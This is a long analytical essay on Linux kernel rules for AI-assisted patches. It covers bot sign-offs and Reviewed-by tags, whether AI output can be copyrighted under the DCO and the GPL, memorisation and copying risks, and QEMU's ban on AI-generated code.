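Software that compares authors with signers can't distinguish these cases either. On May 25, four days after Kroah-Hartman's objection, Brown (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc5*, reported "missing author" warnings for three of the source trees that feed linux-next, where developers test maintainers' pending work together. The same syzbot commit caused all three warnings. Brown explained that its author was a bot, "which can't sign things off".

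By then Nogikh had already sent a second version. In *[PATCH v2] signal*, he listed only one change, that he was resending it from his own name "to comply with the rules", but he also moved syzbot to the Assisted-by line, next to the Gemini models. Brauner applied this version on May 22. The warnings probably appeared anyway because an unrelated build problem had kept linux-next on an older copy of Brauner's tree. The fix was copied to other systems with the new names. *[PATCH OLK-6.6] signal*, the copy for the Linux distribution openEuler, has Nogikh's sign-off followed by Brauner's.

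Google also changed syzbot so that its patches now open with a "From:" line naming whoever reviewed the patch and approved sending it. Intel's robot had used Wu's name the same way in 2018. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the people named on syzbot's patches would now be responsible for a tool's patch and should expect others to "just blindly reject them".

Kroah-Hartman had once accepted a patch with the same mismatch himself. An older commit for the rockchip efuse driver lists "kbuild test robot" as its author, but the first sign-off is Wu's and the last is Kroah-Hartman's.

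| Patch | Author | First sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Rockchip driver, undated | kbuild test robot | Fengguang Wu |
| Sound driver, 2018 | Fengguang Wu | Fengguang Wu |
| OMAP2 code, 2022 | kernel test robot | kernel test robot |
| Signal fix, first version, 2026 | syzbot | Aleksandr Nogikh |
| Signal fix, second version, 2026 | Aleksandr Nogikh | Aleksandr Nogikh |

A check that only compares the two names finds gaps in the chain, but it doesn't test whether the signer is a person. It would pass the 2022 patch, which nobody had vouched for, and flag the first version of the signal fix, which Nogikh had signed.

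Making Nogikh the author closed the gap, but the author field now shows who is responsible for these patches rather than who wrote them. Brauner compared this with scripts, whose output developers have long submitted under their own names. The developer does much less of the work, though, when a model works out why the kernel misbehaves and chooses the fix than when a script renames a function in a hundred files, because the developer using the script has already decided what to change. The signal fix at least links to syzbot's record of the AI job, so readers can find out where it came from.

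### A bot that approved of patches

Five days before the syzbot exchange, kernel developers had a more heated argument about the Reviewed-by tag. Sashiko, a program that uses an LLM to review patches from the mailing lists, had started adding the tag in its own name when it found nothing wrong with a patch.

In *Stop false review statements*, Krzysztof Kozlowski (2026) told the bot, "You are a bot, a tool," and promised to reject every such Reviewed-by tag. Guenter Roeck, who maintains the kernel's hardware-monitoring code and had agreed to Sashiko's emails there, asked which rule prohibited such tags. He knew of a policy on AI contributions, but not of one that stopped an AI from giving a Reviewed-by tag.

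Kozlowski quoted three phrases from the documentation. The reviewer's statement begins "By offering my Reviewed-by: tag, I state that", and a tool can't say "I" or state anything. The documentation calls the tag "a statement of opinion", and a tool has no opinions. It also lets "any interested reviewer" offer the tag, and in English a reviewer is a person. Roeck replied that this was only Kozlowski's opinion until somebody spelled it out, and that he would ignore the rejections in his own area. Kozlowski asked sarcastically whether he should send a patch with a dictionary definition of "reviewer".

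They also disagreed about how reliable the bot was. Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80 to 90% of its findings were false alarms. Roeck had seen about that share of correct findings, and he trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones. Kozlowski rightly treated this as a side issue, because his argument would exclude any program, even a perfect reviewer.

Jonathan Corbet, who had written the text they were quoting, explained that automated reviewers "weren't really on the radar at that time", so he could not claim that it took a position on LLMs. But he and everyone who had agreed to it were thinking of human reviewers, an assumption nobody had yet had a reason to write down. "Adding bots seems like a stretch to me," he said.

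Other developers gave practical reasons against Reviewed-by tags from bots. Konstantin Ryabitsev pointed out that the kernel's tools often copy later emails about a piece of code to the people in its Reviewed-by lines, and nobody reads those emails if the address belongs to a bot. He also considered the tag a "binding responsibility" for the change. Laurent Pinchart argued that early tags from new reviewers may not be worth much either, but that new reviewers, unlike bots, learn from the answers they get.

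Jani Nikula, who works on graphics drivers, said that parts of the graphics code require at least two people to be involved in a patch, and that a Reviewed-by tag is one way to record the second person. If a bot's tag counted, one person could meet the requirement alone. Nikula also found a bot's approval harder to use than its criticism, because an approval gives a maintainer nothing specific to check against the code. Its value also depends on which model is running under the name "Sashiko" and how much computing it used.

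The dispute over the tag itself ended within hours. Roman Gushchin, who runs Sashiko, said he had only wanted to let maintainers see whether a review had found problems without visiting its website. He had picked Reviewed-by as the obvious form, and noted that the kernel had used Reported-by tags for tools for years. Kroah-Hartman saw a "subtle difference", since Reported-by records that a problem exists. Anyone can verify a reported bug, whoever found it, while readers of a Reviewed-by tag have to rely on the reviewer's judgment. Kroah-Hartman suggested giving the result in an ordinary sentence that the kernel's tools would not pick up as a tag. Gushchin, who had already paused the Reviewed-by tags, agreed.

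The developers couldn't agree on a replacement. Corbet suggested "Scanned-by", and Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo suggested "AI-analysed-by". Kozlowski asked why the permanent history needed either, when nobody recorded the results of checkpatch or other checking programs there. Geert Uytterhoeven thought "Scanned-by" would show little more than that an email had arrived. Mauro Carvalho Chehab objected that two runs of an LLM on the same code may give different results, and he preferred to mention a tool in the text when its findings had led to a change. He had searched the kernel's history, where tools already got credit without a special tag, and found 13,140 lines that mention Smatch and 4,267 that mention Coverity, both older programs for finding bugs, and 138 that mention Sashiko.

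Roeck never got the explicit rule he had asked for. The discussion stopped after three days without a change to the documentation, so the ban on bots' Reviewed-by tags depended on Gushchin's agreement and on how most of the others interpreted the old text.

### What the 2026 rule added

Kroah-Hartman had better grounds for "always" than Kozlowski had, because the sign-off's certificate uses the word "person" and the instructions called for a real name, while the text for Reviewed-by only implied a human reader. The case against a robot's sign-off weakened in 2023, when Torvalds replaced the real name with "a known identity". An operator could then have argued that Intel's test robot met the new wording, since kernel developers know the robot and someone at Intel answers its email. The ban in the AI policy removes that argument for AI agents.

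The ban does not cover the robot, at least as it worked in 2022, because a program that runs Coccinelle scripts isn't an AI agent. Kroah-Hartman's statement was broader than the rule because it referred to any "tool". For ordinary scripts, developers still have to rely on the certificate and on custom.

In another respect, the rule is stricter than earlier practice, because it forbids an agent to add any sign-off, even one in a person's name. Previously, a sign-off had to name a real person, but that person didn't have to add it. Torvalds accepted in 2004 that one developer could add another's sign-off with permission. The robot's patches from 2015 and 2018 went out with Wu's sign-off, and Brown applied at least one of them.

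Kroah-Hartman seems to have still applied the older standard in May 2026, a month after the new one came out. He wanted a person to take responsibility for syzbot's patches, and he didn't ask whether Nogikh or the bot had put Nogikh's name on them. syzbot now fills in the author's name automatically once a person has approved the patch. If it adds the sign-off the same way, it breaks the rule as written, even though a person has read the patch and agreed to answer for it.

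## Can a person certify AI-written code if no one holds copyright in it?

A person can probably certify AI-written code even if no one holds copyright in it. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) requires the signer to have the right to submit the code, and if nobody owns the code, nobody can use copyright to stop them. But the certificate's wording fits badly when an AI system wrote the whole patch. Accepting such patches also has a downside for the kernel, because no one can enforce the GPL over the AI-written part on its own, at least in the United States.

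### Three patches

Suppose Maria Keller sends in three patches for her network-card driver. She writes the first one herself, while a coding assistant suggests variable names and finishes a few lines. For the second, an agent drafts 200 lines that let the card save power. Keller then rewrites the error handling, cuts a third of the code and reorganises the rest. The third patch fixes the memory leak. The agent found the leak and wrote the fix. Keller reads the patch, tests it on her own card and changes nothing.

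Clause (a) of the DCO covers a contribution "created in whole or in part by me". The first patch fits easily. The second does too, because Keller wrote some of it and the clause sets no minimum for her share.

The third patch is difficult. Keller could argue that she created it with a tool, much as a photographer creates a picture with a camera. The clause doesn't mention authorship or copyright, and the ordinary meaning of "created" might cover this. But someone who asks a colleague to fix a leak and then checks the result wouldn't normally claim to have created the fix. Keller could also write the commit message herself and count it as part of the contribution. That might satisfy the letter of the clause, but she would be relying on a paragraph of English to certify code she had no part in writing.

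Clause (b) covers work based on earlier work under an open-source licence. If no one owns the agent's output, it has no such licence, because only an owner can grant one. The existing driver is licensed, and the patch changes it, so Keller might say that she is submitting the driver "with modifications". However, the clause describes those modifications as "created in whole or in part by me", which raises the same problem again. Clause (c) requires another person to have already certified the patch, and no one has.

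On a strict reading, then, no clause covers the third patch. The kernel's developers evidently don't read the certificate that strictly, since their documentation tells people to sign off AI-generated code and its examples include a function that a chatbot wrote. The project must therefore count code that a person had a tool generate as "created by me", or at least overlook the difference. Keller isn't deceiving any maintainer by following those instructions. The strict reading would matter mainly if an outsider, such as a judge, had to decide what she had certified.

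### Human authorship in American law

Whether anyone owns these patches depends on copyright law, and American law requires a human author. In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He said his "Creativity Machine" had made it autonomously, and the Office refused to register it.

A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. The court found that many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are people. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without comment, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026).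 The ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court can still take up the question in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) explains.

The case has limited bearing on kernel patches. Thaler had said that no person contributed to the picture, so the courts didn't have to decide how much human contribution would be enough for copyright. Keller did contribute to the leak fix by giving the agent its task, reading the result and testing it.

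The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the most detailed official answer on such cases. It doesn't bind the courts, but the Office applies its reasoning when people try to register their work. Copyright is unaffected if AI only assists a human author, and there is none if AI generates everything. If a work combines human writing and AI output, the person holds copyright in what they wrote, including their creative changes to the output and their creative arrangement of it, but not in the AI-generated material itself.

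Keller therefore owns her first patch, assuming her employer has no claim to it. In the second, she owns the error handling she rewrote and perhaps the way she reorganised the code, but no one owns the lines that remain from the agent's draft. Probably no one owns the third patch.

### Why prompts don't count

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, however detailed, don't make the user an author, because the user supplies ideas and the system determines how they are expressed. As an example, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture left out some of what the prompt specified, such as highly detailed wood, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the cat looked very different. The Office's report also cites research by Shuyin Ouyang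 and colleagues on similar variation in code generated by ChatGPT.

Prompting an AI many times doesn't make a person the author of its output either. The US Copyright Office compares repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, and American copyright law doesn't protect work merely because it took effort. The Office also rejects the idea that choosing a favorite output makes someone its author.

The closest precedent for programmers is *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a 1989 case in which a woman had told programmers what her company needed from its software but had taken no part in the coding. The court held that she was not an author of the program. Keller's instructions to her agent look much the same, but unlike those programmers, her agent can't own the code it writes.

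Copyright also doesn't cover much of what kernel developers value in a patch. It protects the particular way someone has written the code, but not the idea or method behind it. If Keller spends a week finding the cause of a crash, works out the solution and has an agent write the ten lines, she has done nearly all the difficult work but may hold no copyright in the patch. Fulfilling the kernel's four duties for submitters doesn't give her copyright either, because none of them is an act of authorship.

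A very small patch may have no copyright owner, even if a person wrote all of it. US copyright law requires only a little creativity, but a patch that frees a buffer in the obvious place may have none. Free-software projects have long tolerated this uncertainty, as the Free Software Foundation's exemption for short changes suggests.

In other patches, such as Levin's AI-written patch for Linux 6.15, an agent mostly rearranges code that people wrote. The Copyright Office registered *Rose Enigma*, an AI-generated image based on a drawing by the artist Kris Kashtanova, but the registration covers only the parts of the drawing still visible in the image. By analogy, if an agent moves a driver to a new interface and keeps most of its lines, the earlier developers still hold copyright in those lines.

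### The case about 624 prompts

Jason Allen is challenging the U.S. Copyright Office's position on prompts in a Colorado federal court. In 2022 he used Midjourney, an image generator, to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times, then retouched the chosen image in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen provided ideas and picked a favourite, and that Midjourney determined what the picture looked like.

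The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes to the picture, but it refused his application because he wouldn't exclude the part that Midjourney generated. So a loss for Allen wouldn't threaten people who edit AI output and claim only their edits. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, and the case was still pending on July 7, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

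A win for Allen would help developers who give agents long, exact instructions. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag support his side, and told the Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own original conception. The Office said its answer could change if future systems give users more control, but that more automation could strengthen its present view. The second case seems closer to an agent that finds and fixes a bug while its user is asleep.

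### Other countries

The same patch may have a copyright owner in another country. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a case in which a blogger had used, without permission, a picture that a man made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that the court started from the premise that copyright requires a human author. But the court found that the man's choice of prompts and settings showed enough intellectual effort to make him the author. China and the United States therefore both require a human author but differ on what a person must do to qualify as one.

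Japan's official guidelines, published in 2024, call for a case-by-case decision on copyright, based on the amount and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts, the selection from several outputs and any later human changes. The American report gives no weight to the number of attempts.

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 departed from the basic rule by giving copyright in computer-generated works with no human author to the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for creating them. For the leak fix, that might be Keller, who set the agent to work, or her employer. The British government has since consulted on abolishing this protection.

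Kernel developers and users live all over the world, so the same patch could be free for anyone to copy in one country and subject to the GPL in another. Signing the certificate is harder to justify under the American position, because in the other countries Keller may own the code and be able to license it.

### The right to submit code that nobody owns

Under clause (a), Keller must also have the right to submit the fix under the file's licence. Copyright lets an owner stop others from copying, so if the leak fix has no owner, neither Keller nor anyone else needs permission to submit it.

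The absence of copyright in new AI-written lines doesn't take away a developer's right to submit them, but she can lack that right for other reasons. Her employment contract or a confidentiality agreement might forbid her to publish the code, and the AI system may have reproduced copyrighted code.

The words "under the open source license" are a little odd, since Keller can't license something she doesn't own. The GPL label at the top of the driver still applies to the code that other people wrote, but it has no legal effect by itself on the lines her agent wrote, at least in the United States. This doesn't make the submission improper, because anyone may include unowned material in a larger work and offer the whole under a licence.

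Kernel developers have for years certified code in which no one holds copyright. The file jhash.h, which contains functions for hash tables, adapts code that its author, Bob Jenkins, placed in the public domain. Works that US federal employees write as part of their official duties also have no domestic copyright, yet employees of the National Security Agency have signed off many patches to SELinux, a kernel security system that the agency originally developed.

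A sign-off has therefore never depended on anyone owning the code. But those NSA employees could truthfully say they had created their patches, and Keller can't say that as easily about the leak fix. The table compares the three patches under American law, leaving aside employers' claims and copied code.

| Patch | Fit with clause (a) | Who owns the new code? |
|---|---|---|
| Keller wrote it with AI suggestions | Good | Keller |
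| An agent drafted it and Keller reworked it | Good | Keller owns her changes, and nobody owns the rest |
| An agent wrote all of it | Only on a generous reading of "created" | Probably nobody |

### Enforcing the GPL over a mixed kernel

The GPL depends on copyright. A company that ignores the GPL's conditions has no permission to copy the code, so the copyright holder can sue for infringement. If no one holds copyright in the code, the company doesn't need permission to copy it.

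If a company sells a Linux router with a driver that an agent wrote entirely by itself, and refuses to release any source code, nobody can sue in the United States over the copying of the driver alone. But the router also contains the kernel's memory management, networking code and much else that people wrote, and the company needs a licence for all of that.

That licence's conditions cover the whole kernel. Section 2 of the GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to license the entire work on the same terms, including parts that would be independent works on their own. Under section 3, a company that ships a compiled program has to provide "all the source code for all modules it contains". These conditions apply to every module, regardless of who wrote it. If the company withholds the driver's source, it breaks the terms on which it may copy the human-written code, and the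 owners of that code can sue.

The unowned code thus gets some protection from the owned code around it, but only while they stay together. Another company could take the AI-written driver out of the kernel, adapt it to its own closed operating system and keep the result secret. A human author could object to this, but if an agent wrote the driver, people could claim copyright only in the parts they wrote, such as lines the agent copied from an older driver.

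This is a loss for developers who chose the GPL so that improvements to their work would stay public. It affects some patches much more than others. A complete driver or a self-contained compression library is worth taking, but a ten-line fix to the scheduler, the code that shares out processor time, is of little use to anyone who doesn't also have the scheduler.

### The critics' argument

The blog LPAR attacked the October 2026 decision to drop the Assisted-by tag, arguing that it would help companies get rid of the GPL. LPAR said that AI output has no copyright in the United States, and that the Copyright Office requires people to disclose which parts of a mixed work are AI-generated before it will protect the rest. It concluded that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux are AI-generated, nobody can claim copyright in it, and American companies will be free to make it proprietary.

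The argument's premise about AI output is correct, but its account of the disclosure rule is wrong. Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, whether or not they register it, as the U.S. Copyright Office states in its brief in the Allen case. The duty to disclose applies to people who apply for registration, which owners of American works generally need before they can sue in the United States. Applicants make the disclosure to the Office, on a form about the work they are claiming, so it doesn't have to appear in the kernel's commit history.

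Applicants have to exclude AI-generated material on the form if there is more than a trivial amount of it, but they can describe it briefly and in general terms rather than line by line. For older material that someone else created, the Office accepts the phrase "some preexisting material". By January 2026, the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI.

An applicant who hides AI material risks having the copyright registration invalidated. The brief cites a 2023 case in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another person's work. Developers therefore have good reason to remember how they wrote their code. But the case doesn't show that one developer's silence would destroy the copyright of thousands of others, who each own their own contributions.

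The Assisted-by tag recorded that a tool had helped with a patch, but not which lines the tool had written, so Keller's three patches would all have carried the same tag.

LPAR also quotes LWN's report that the maintainers worried about companies using LLMs to keep private kernels, and takes this as a sign that they understood the threat to the GPL. But the GPL has always let a company change the kernel for its own use without publishing anything, and requires sharing only when the company distributes the result. LLMs may make private kernels cheaper to maintain, but that would be true even if someone held copyright in every line.

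The critics have a stronger argument about evidence. In a lawsuit, the defendant could say that an AI system wrote the disputed lines and ask the developer to prove otherwise. Patrick McHardy and Christoph Hellwig both struggled in German courts to show which kernel code was theirs, even though neither faced a claim that AI had written it. Such cases are harder without a record of AI use, particularly if the developer has forgotten how they wrote a patch or has left the company that owns it.

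### How much of the kernel has an owner?

Developers can use old releases and mailing-list archives to show when most of the kernel's code appeared, which rebuts a defendant who claims that an LLM wrote it. The kernel had around 40 million lines of code by early 2025, before coding agents were writing many patches for it, and a court is unlikely to believe that an LLM wrote a function from 2009. Someone who wants to enforce the GPL can base the case on code of that age, which is in almost every product that runs Linux. Under the American rule of the author's life plus 70 years, that code will also stay under copyright for most of this century, and some of it for longer.

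AI-written patches are still a small addition to this. Even if AI had helped with half the commits Levin counted for Linux 7.3, far more than the tag showed, that would be about 9,000 patches. Many would be small fixes, and many would be partly written by people. Human editing keeps some copyright in those patches, though developers shouldn't rely on it for much. If a maintainer asks for changes and the submitter passes the request to an agent, the new version has no more human authorship than the old one.

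The maintainers' choice of which patches to accept probably adds little copyright protection. American law can protect a creative selection or arrangement, as it did for a comic book whose author combined AI-generated pictures with her own text. But maintainers mostly choose patches because they work and fit the existing design, so it would be hard to show that the selection was creative in the legal sense. The owners of the code itself have a much stronger claim.

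The critics' worry becomes more serious as developers replace old code. If agents come to write whole drivers and subsystems, a growing part of Linux will be code that anyone in the United States may copy into proprietary software. A tag in the commit wouldn't prevent that, because recording that an agent wrote a driver doesn't give anyone copyright in it. At most, a tag could help a developer who wrote part of the driver show which part, and only if it were much more precise than Assisted-by was. Developers who care about enforcing the GPL over new code would do better to keep their drafts and session logs.

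## Can a person know that AI-written code copies no one else's?

No one can be certain. A model can reproduce part of its training data without any sign that it has done so, and the person who signs the patch usually can't trace the code to its source. The kernel's maintainers accept this risk and hold the submitter responsible for what the sign-off certifies. QEMU, an emulator project, uses the same certificate but decided it could not accept the risk and banned AI-written code.

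Copying is a more serious problem for a signer than the lack of copyright in new AI-written code. If Maria Keller's agent reproduces forty lines from a company's product, the company still owns them, and Keller has no right to submit them, even if she acts in good faith.

### How a model memorises code

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely next time. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, such as that a driver should free a buffer it has allocated. But if the same passage appears many times in the training data, the adjustments add up until the model predicts each of its tokens with near certainty. Given the opening lines, the model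 then reproduces the rest, which researchers call memorisation.

A model's parameters contain no list of sources. The model produces a memorised function one token at a time, just as it produces a new one. If Keller asks her agent whether it copied the function, the agent predicts its answer in the same way, with no record of its training to check.

In July 2021, soon after GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, the programmer Armin Ronacher got it to reproduce a function from the video game Quake III that quickly estimates an inverse square root, including the original programmers' comments. Copilot then suggested the wrong licence notice. The following year Tim Davis, a computer science professor, showed Copilot producing a matrix function from his own library without its licence, even though he had turned on the setting that blocks matches with public code.

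A model doesn't always reproduce memorised code word for word. It may rename variables or reorder a few lines, so a tool that searches for exact matches can miss a copy that may still infringe copyright.

### How often it happens

Some studies of memorisation measure how much of the training data a researcher can extract from a model, and others measure how much of the model's output is copied. Someone signing a patch needs the second figure, but people often quote the first.

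In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues measured how much of their training data language models memorise. They gave models the beginnings of passages from that data and checked whether the next 50 tokens the models produced matched the original exactly. Models reproduced more passages when the models were larger, when the prompts were longer, and when the passages appeared more often in the data. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, though this doesn't mean that 1% of what it writes is copied.

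In 2021, GitHub studied how often Copilot copied existing code in its suggestions to several hundred employees. It found about one clear case for every ten weeks that one person used the tool. Most of the copied passages appeared in many public files, and Copilot tended to reproduce them when it had little context, such as in a nearly empty file.

*LiCoEval* (2025), a more recent test by Xu and colleagues, asked 14 models to write functions that already existed in open-source projects, then counted results so similar to existing code that independent creation was implausible. Even for the best-performing models, these made up 0.88% to 2.01% of the output. Most models also failed to give the correct licence for the code they had reproduced, especially when it was a copyleft licence such as the GPL.

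If that rate applied to the roughly 1,850 commits in Linux 7.3 with an Assisted-by tag, between 16 and 37 of them would contain closely copied code. This estimate is probably too high for the tagged commits, because the test asked for complete functions that already existed, while many kernel patches change a few lines of code that exists nowhere else. However, developers used AI in many more commits than they tagged. The tested models are also older than those available in late 2026, which are more capable and whose makers have had time to add filters, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

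Ellie (2026), an outsider, gave a higher estimate in *Concerns about AI code in the kernel*, a message sent to the kernel mailing list in May 2026. Ellie cited a study as evidence that at least 2 to 5% of a model's output is plagiarised even when nobody tries to provoke it. But the 2023 study examined ordinary English text by GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the figure is a poor guide to code from a current agent. Ellie also cited stronger evidence, the finding by Carlini and colleagues that memorisation grows with model size unless developers act to reduce it.

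The companies' safeguards have not eliminated copying. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues extracted about three quarters of the first Harry Potter book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass its safeguards. They were trying to extract a famous book, though, which is very different from asking for a bug fix.

### Two lawsuits

The American case closest to the kernel's problem is *Doe v. GitHub*. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, which made the model Copilot used. They alleged that Copilot reproduced their open-source code without the copyright notices and licence terms that must accompany it. Their main claim relied on section 1202 of the American copyright statute, which prohibits removing information such as the author's name from a work. They did not claim ordinary copyright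 infringement.

In 2024 the judge dismissed that claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. They had cited research on memorisation, but the judge noted that, according to that research, Copilot rarely emitted memorised code in ordinary use. The judge did not dismiss a claim that the defendants had breached the open-source licences. The judge let the programmers appeal immediately on whether section 1202 requires an identical copy, and the federal appeals court for the western states agreed to hear the appeal.

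The 2024 decision gives kernel developers little protection. It didn't establish that Copilot's output is free of infringement, because the programmers hadn't asked the court to decide that. Substantial similarity in the protected parts of the code can be enough for an ordinary infringement claim, even if the copy isn't identical. The defendants were companies that make an AI tool, so the court didn't consider what happens to a person who publishes the tool's output under their own name.

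A German court went further in November 2025. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the words of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that OpenAI's models contained legal copies of the lyrics, in the sense that copyright law counts them as copies, even though the lyrics existed there only as numerical parameters. Germany allows people to copy works in order to analyse text and data, but the court held that this exception did not cover lasting memorisation. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting the company's argument that users were responsible. OpenAI could appeal.

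The ruling is harder to apply to code than to song lyrics, because a court would first have to decide whether the copied lines were original enough to protect, which is seldom in doubt for lyrics. The ruling on who is responsible for the answers wouldn't necessarily help Keller, because if she publishes the copied code in a patch, that is her own act, whatever OpenAI or another company did before.

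Neither court had to decide whether everything a model writes is a copy of its training data. An illegal copy of one song in a model doesn't mean that a driver written by the same model infringes anybody's rights. At the 2025 Maintainers Summit, Steven Rostedt worried that a court might rule against a model years after the kernel had accepted its code. A ruling about what the model contains might not require kernel developers to remove anything. A ruling that a particular function copies somebody's code would, but developers would know which function to remove.

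### The kernel maintainers' answer

In August 2025 Sasha Levin told other kernel developers that the project was already implicitly following the Linux Foundation's guidance on generative AI. In Corbet's summary, the developer should make sure that the tool places no restrictions on the code it generates and that the code contains no pre-existing copyrighted material. The guidance allows such material if the contributor has the owner's permission, for instance through a compatible open-source licence, and passes on the necessary notices.

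Keller can check the first condition by reading her agent's terms of service. The second is harder to check. Michal Hocko, a kernel developer, called the guidance "quite vague" and asked how maintainers could be expected to know whether a patch met the conditions. Levin answered that the submitter's sign-off is meant to give them that assurance. As with any other patch, contributors must be sure they have the right to submit it before they sign off.

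Levin's answer settles who is responsible but doesn't explain how that person is supposed to know whether the code copies someone else's, which is as hard for the submitter to tell as for the maintainer. Corbet made the same criticism in his report and warned that a successful copyright claim over AI-written code could put the kernel in another dispute like the one with SCO.

The maintainers discussed this again in Tokyo that December, and Greg Kroah-Hartman said the existing sign-off process should cover the legal side. LWN reported three other replies to Rostedt. Ted Ts'o said the same copyright problems exist without AI. Developers can submit patches without the approval their employer requires, and so without the right to submit them, but he said this has almost never caused trouble. Jiri Kosina thought the problem could grow because AI makes it so easy to produce code. Dave Airlie said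 that if an LLM puts copyrighted code into a patch, the code probably came from the kernel itself.

Ts'o's comparison fits the kernel project, which has always depended on statements it can't verify, better than it fits the individual signer. An employee who skips the company's approval process knows about it, or could find out by asking a manager. But Keller can ask her manager, her agent and the company that sells it, and still not learn where a particular function came from.

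Airlie's argument is probably the maintainers' best reason not to worry much. Models are most likely to memorise code that appears many times in their training data, and public repositories contain a huge number of copies of the kernel. A model given a prompt full of kernel code is also most likely to continue with more kernel code. If Keller's agent reproduces a function from another network driver licensed under GPL-2.0-only, she is already allowed to use it, although she should keep any copyright notice that belongs with it.

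This is less reassuring for code that isn't specific to the kernel. Compression, encryption and sorting routines exist in many other projects, under many licences. A driver may also resemble one that the hardware's manufacturer wrote for another operating system. If the manufacturer kept that driver private, the model is unlikely to have learned it, but some companies have accidentally published source code, and a model may have trained on a copy.

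### Does "to the best of my knowledge" cover an honest signer?

Suppose Keller's agent adds a 60-line compression routine to her driver. Two years later, somebody notices that it matches a routine in a library under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence is open-source, but the Free Software Foundation considers it incompatible with version 2 of the GPL. Keller had never heard of the library, and nothing in the code suggested it came from one.

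If Keller relied on clause (a) of the DCO, which has no exception for honest mistakes, her statement that she had the right to submit the routine was false.

The words "to the best of my knowledge" in clause (b) apply to the licence of the "previous work" on which the contribution is based. A signer can rely on them only if she has some previous work in mind and some reason to believe that its licence is suitable. Keller could say this about the existing driver, which she knew she was changing, but she had no beliefs about the library at all.

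On a more generous reading, Keller was certifying that, as far as she knew, everything behind the patch had a suitable licence. Her statement would then be true, but the certificate would be easier to sign the less a person knew, which is odd for a document meant to record where code came from.

So the phrase doesn't clearly protect Keller, although she is unlikely to suffer much for a false statement made in good faith. The DCO sets no penalty, and other developers would probably treat the copying as an accident, at least the first time. The library's owner could still demand the routine's removal from the kernel.

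Programmers who write all their code by hand face a milder form of this problem. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from an older hit. A programmer can likewise reproduce code they read years ago and believe it is their own. Nobody who signs under clause (a) can rule this out, so developers have always had to treat the certificate as a statement of honest belief, even where its wording is absolute.

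But a programmer has some basis for that belief. Ana Ruiz, who wrote the sensor fix, knows where she has worked and roughly which projects she has studied. Keller doesn't know what her agent's model was trained on, and the company that sells the agent may not tell her. She can search for distinctive lines and run a tool that compares the patch with public code, but these will not find a close match in code that is private or missing from the tool's index. Her main reason for believing the routine is original is that copying is rare.

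### Why QEMU came to the opposite conclusion

QEMU's developers thought this was not a sufficient basis for signing. Their policy, *Code provenance*, reproduces the same certificate word for word and bars contributors from submitting anything that includes or derives from AI-generated content. The project declines any contribution that its developers know or suspect breaks this rule. Contributors may still use AI to research, debug and analyse code, as long as none of its output ends up in the patch. Under this policy, Keller's agent could find the memory leak, but she would have to write the fix herself.

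Under QEMU's policy, a signer has "to fully understand the copyright and license status" of a contribution. According to the policy, that status has no settled legal foundation for AI output. Training data often includes material under restrictive terms. Even a model trained only on open-source code would have learned from code under many licences, some incompatible with QEMU's, as in the Apache library example. It is therefore unclear how a contributor could comply with clause (b) or (c), and the project isn't willing or able to take the legal risk.

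Most of QEMU's argument is correct, but its premise is stricter than the DCO, which doesn't require full understanding and, in clause (b), expressly allows for limited knowledge. If signers had to fully understand the legal status of every line, many ordinary patches would fail too. The policy also doesn't address whether AI output could fit clause (a), the clause that kernel developers seem to stretch to cover it. QEMU's decision is easier to defend as a choice about risk than as the only reading of the certificate.

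QEMU's developers have also struggled to define exceptions to the ban. At one stage the policy required anyone seeking an exception to show that the copyright status of a tool's output was clear in relation to its training. Paolo Bonzini objected in *docs/code-provenance* that he didn't think anyone knew how to do that, so the process was impossible to use. He argued that AI tools could be useful for simple rewriting jobs, such as changing every call to a certain function.

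The project then adopted a looser process, in which contributors explain what they want to use AI for and why they can credibly claim to comply with the DCO in that case. Bonzini wrote in the commit message that such exceptions do not "solve the AI copyright problem". An exception means that the project is comfortable with the argument for a position that a reasonable contributor could hold. This process is much closer to the kernel's approach than the ban is, because it lets a person sign in good faith without proof, at least for some kinds of change.

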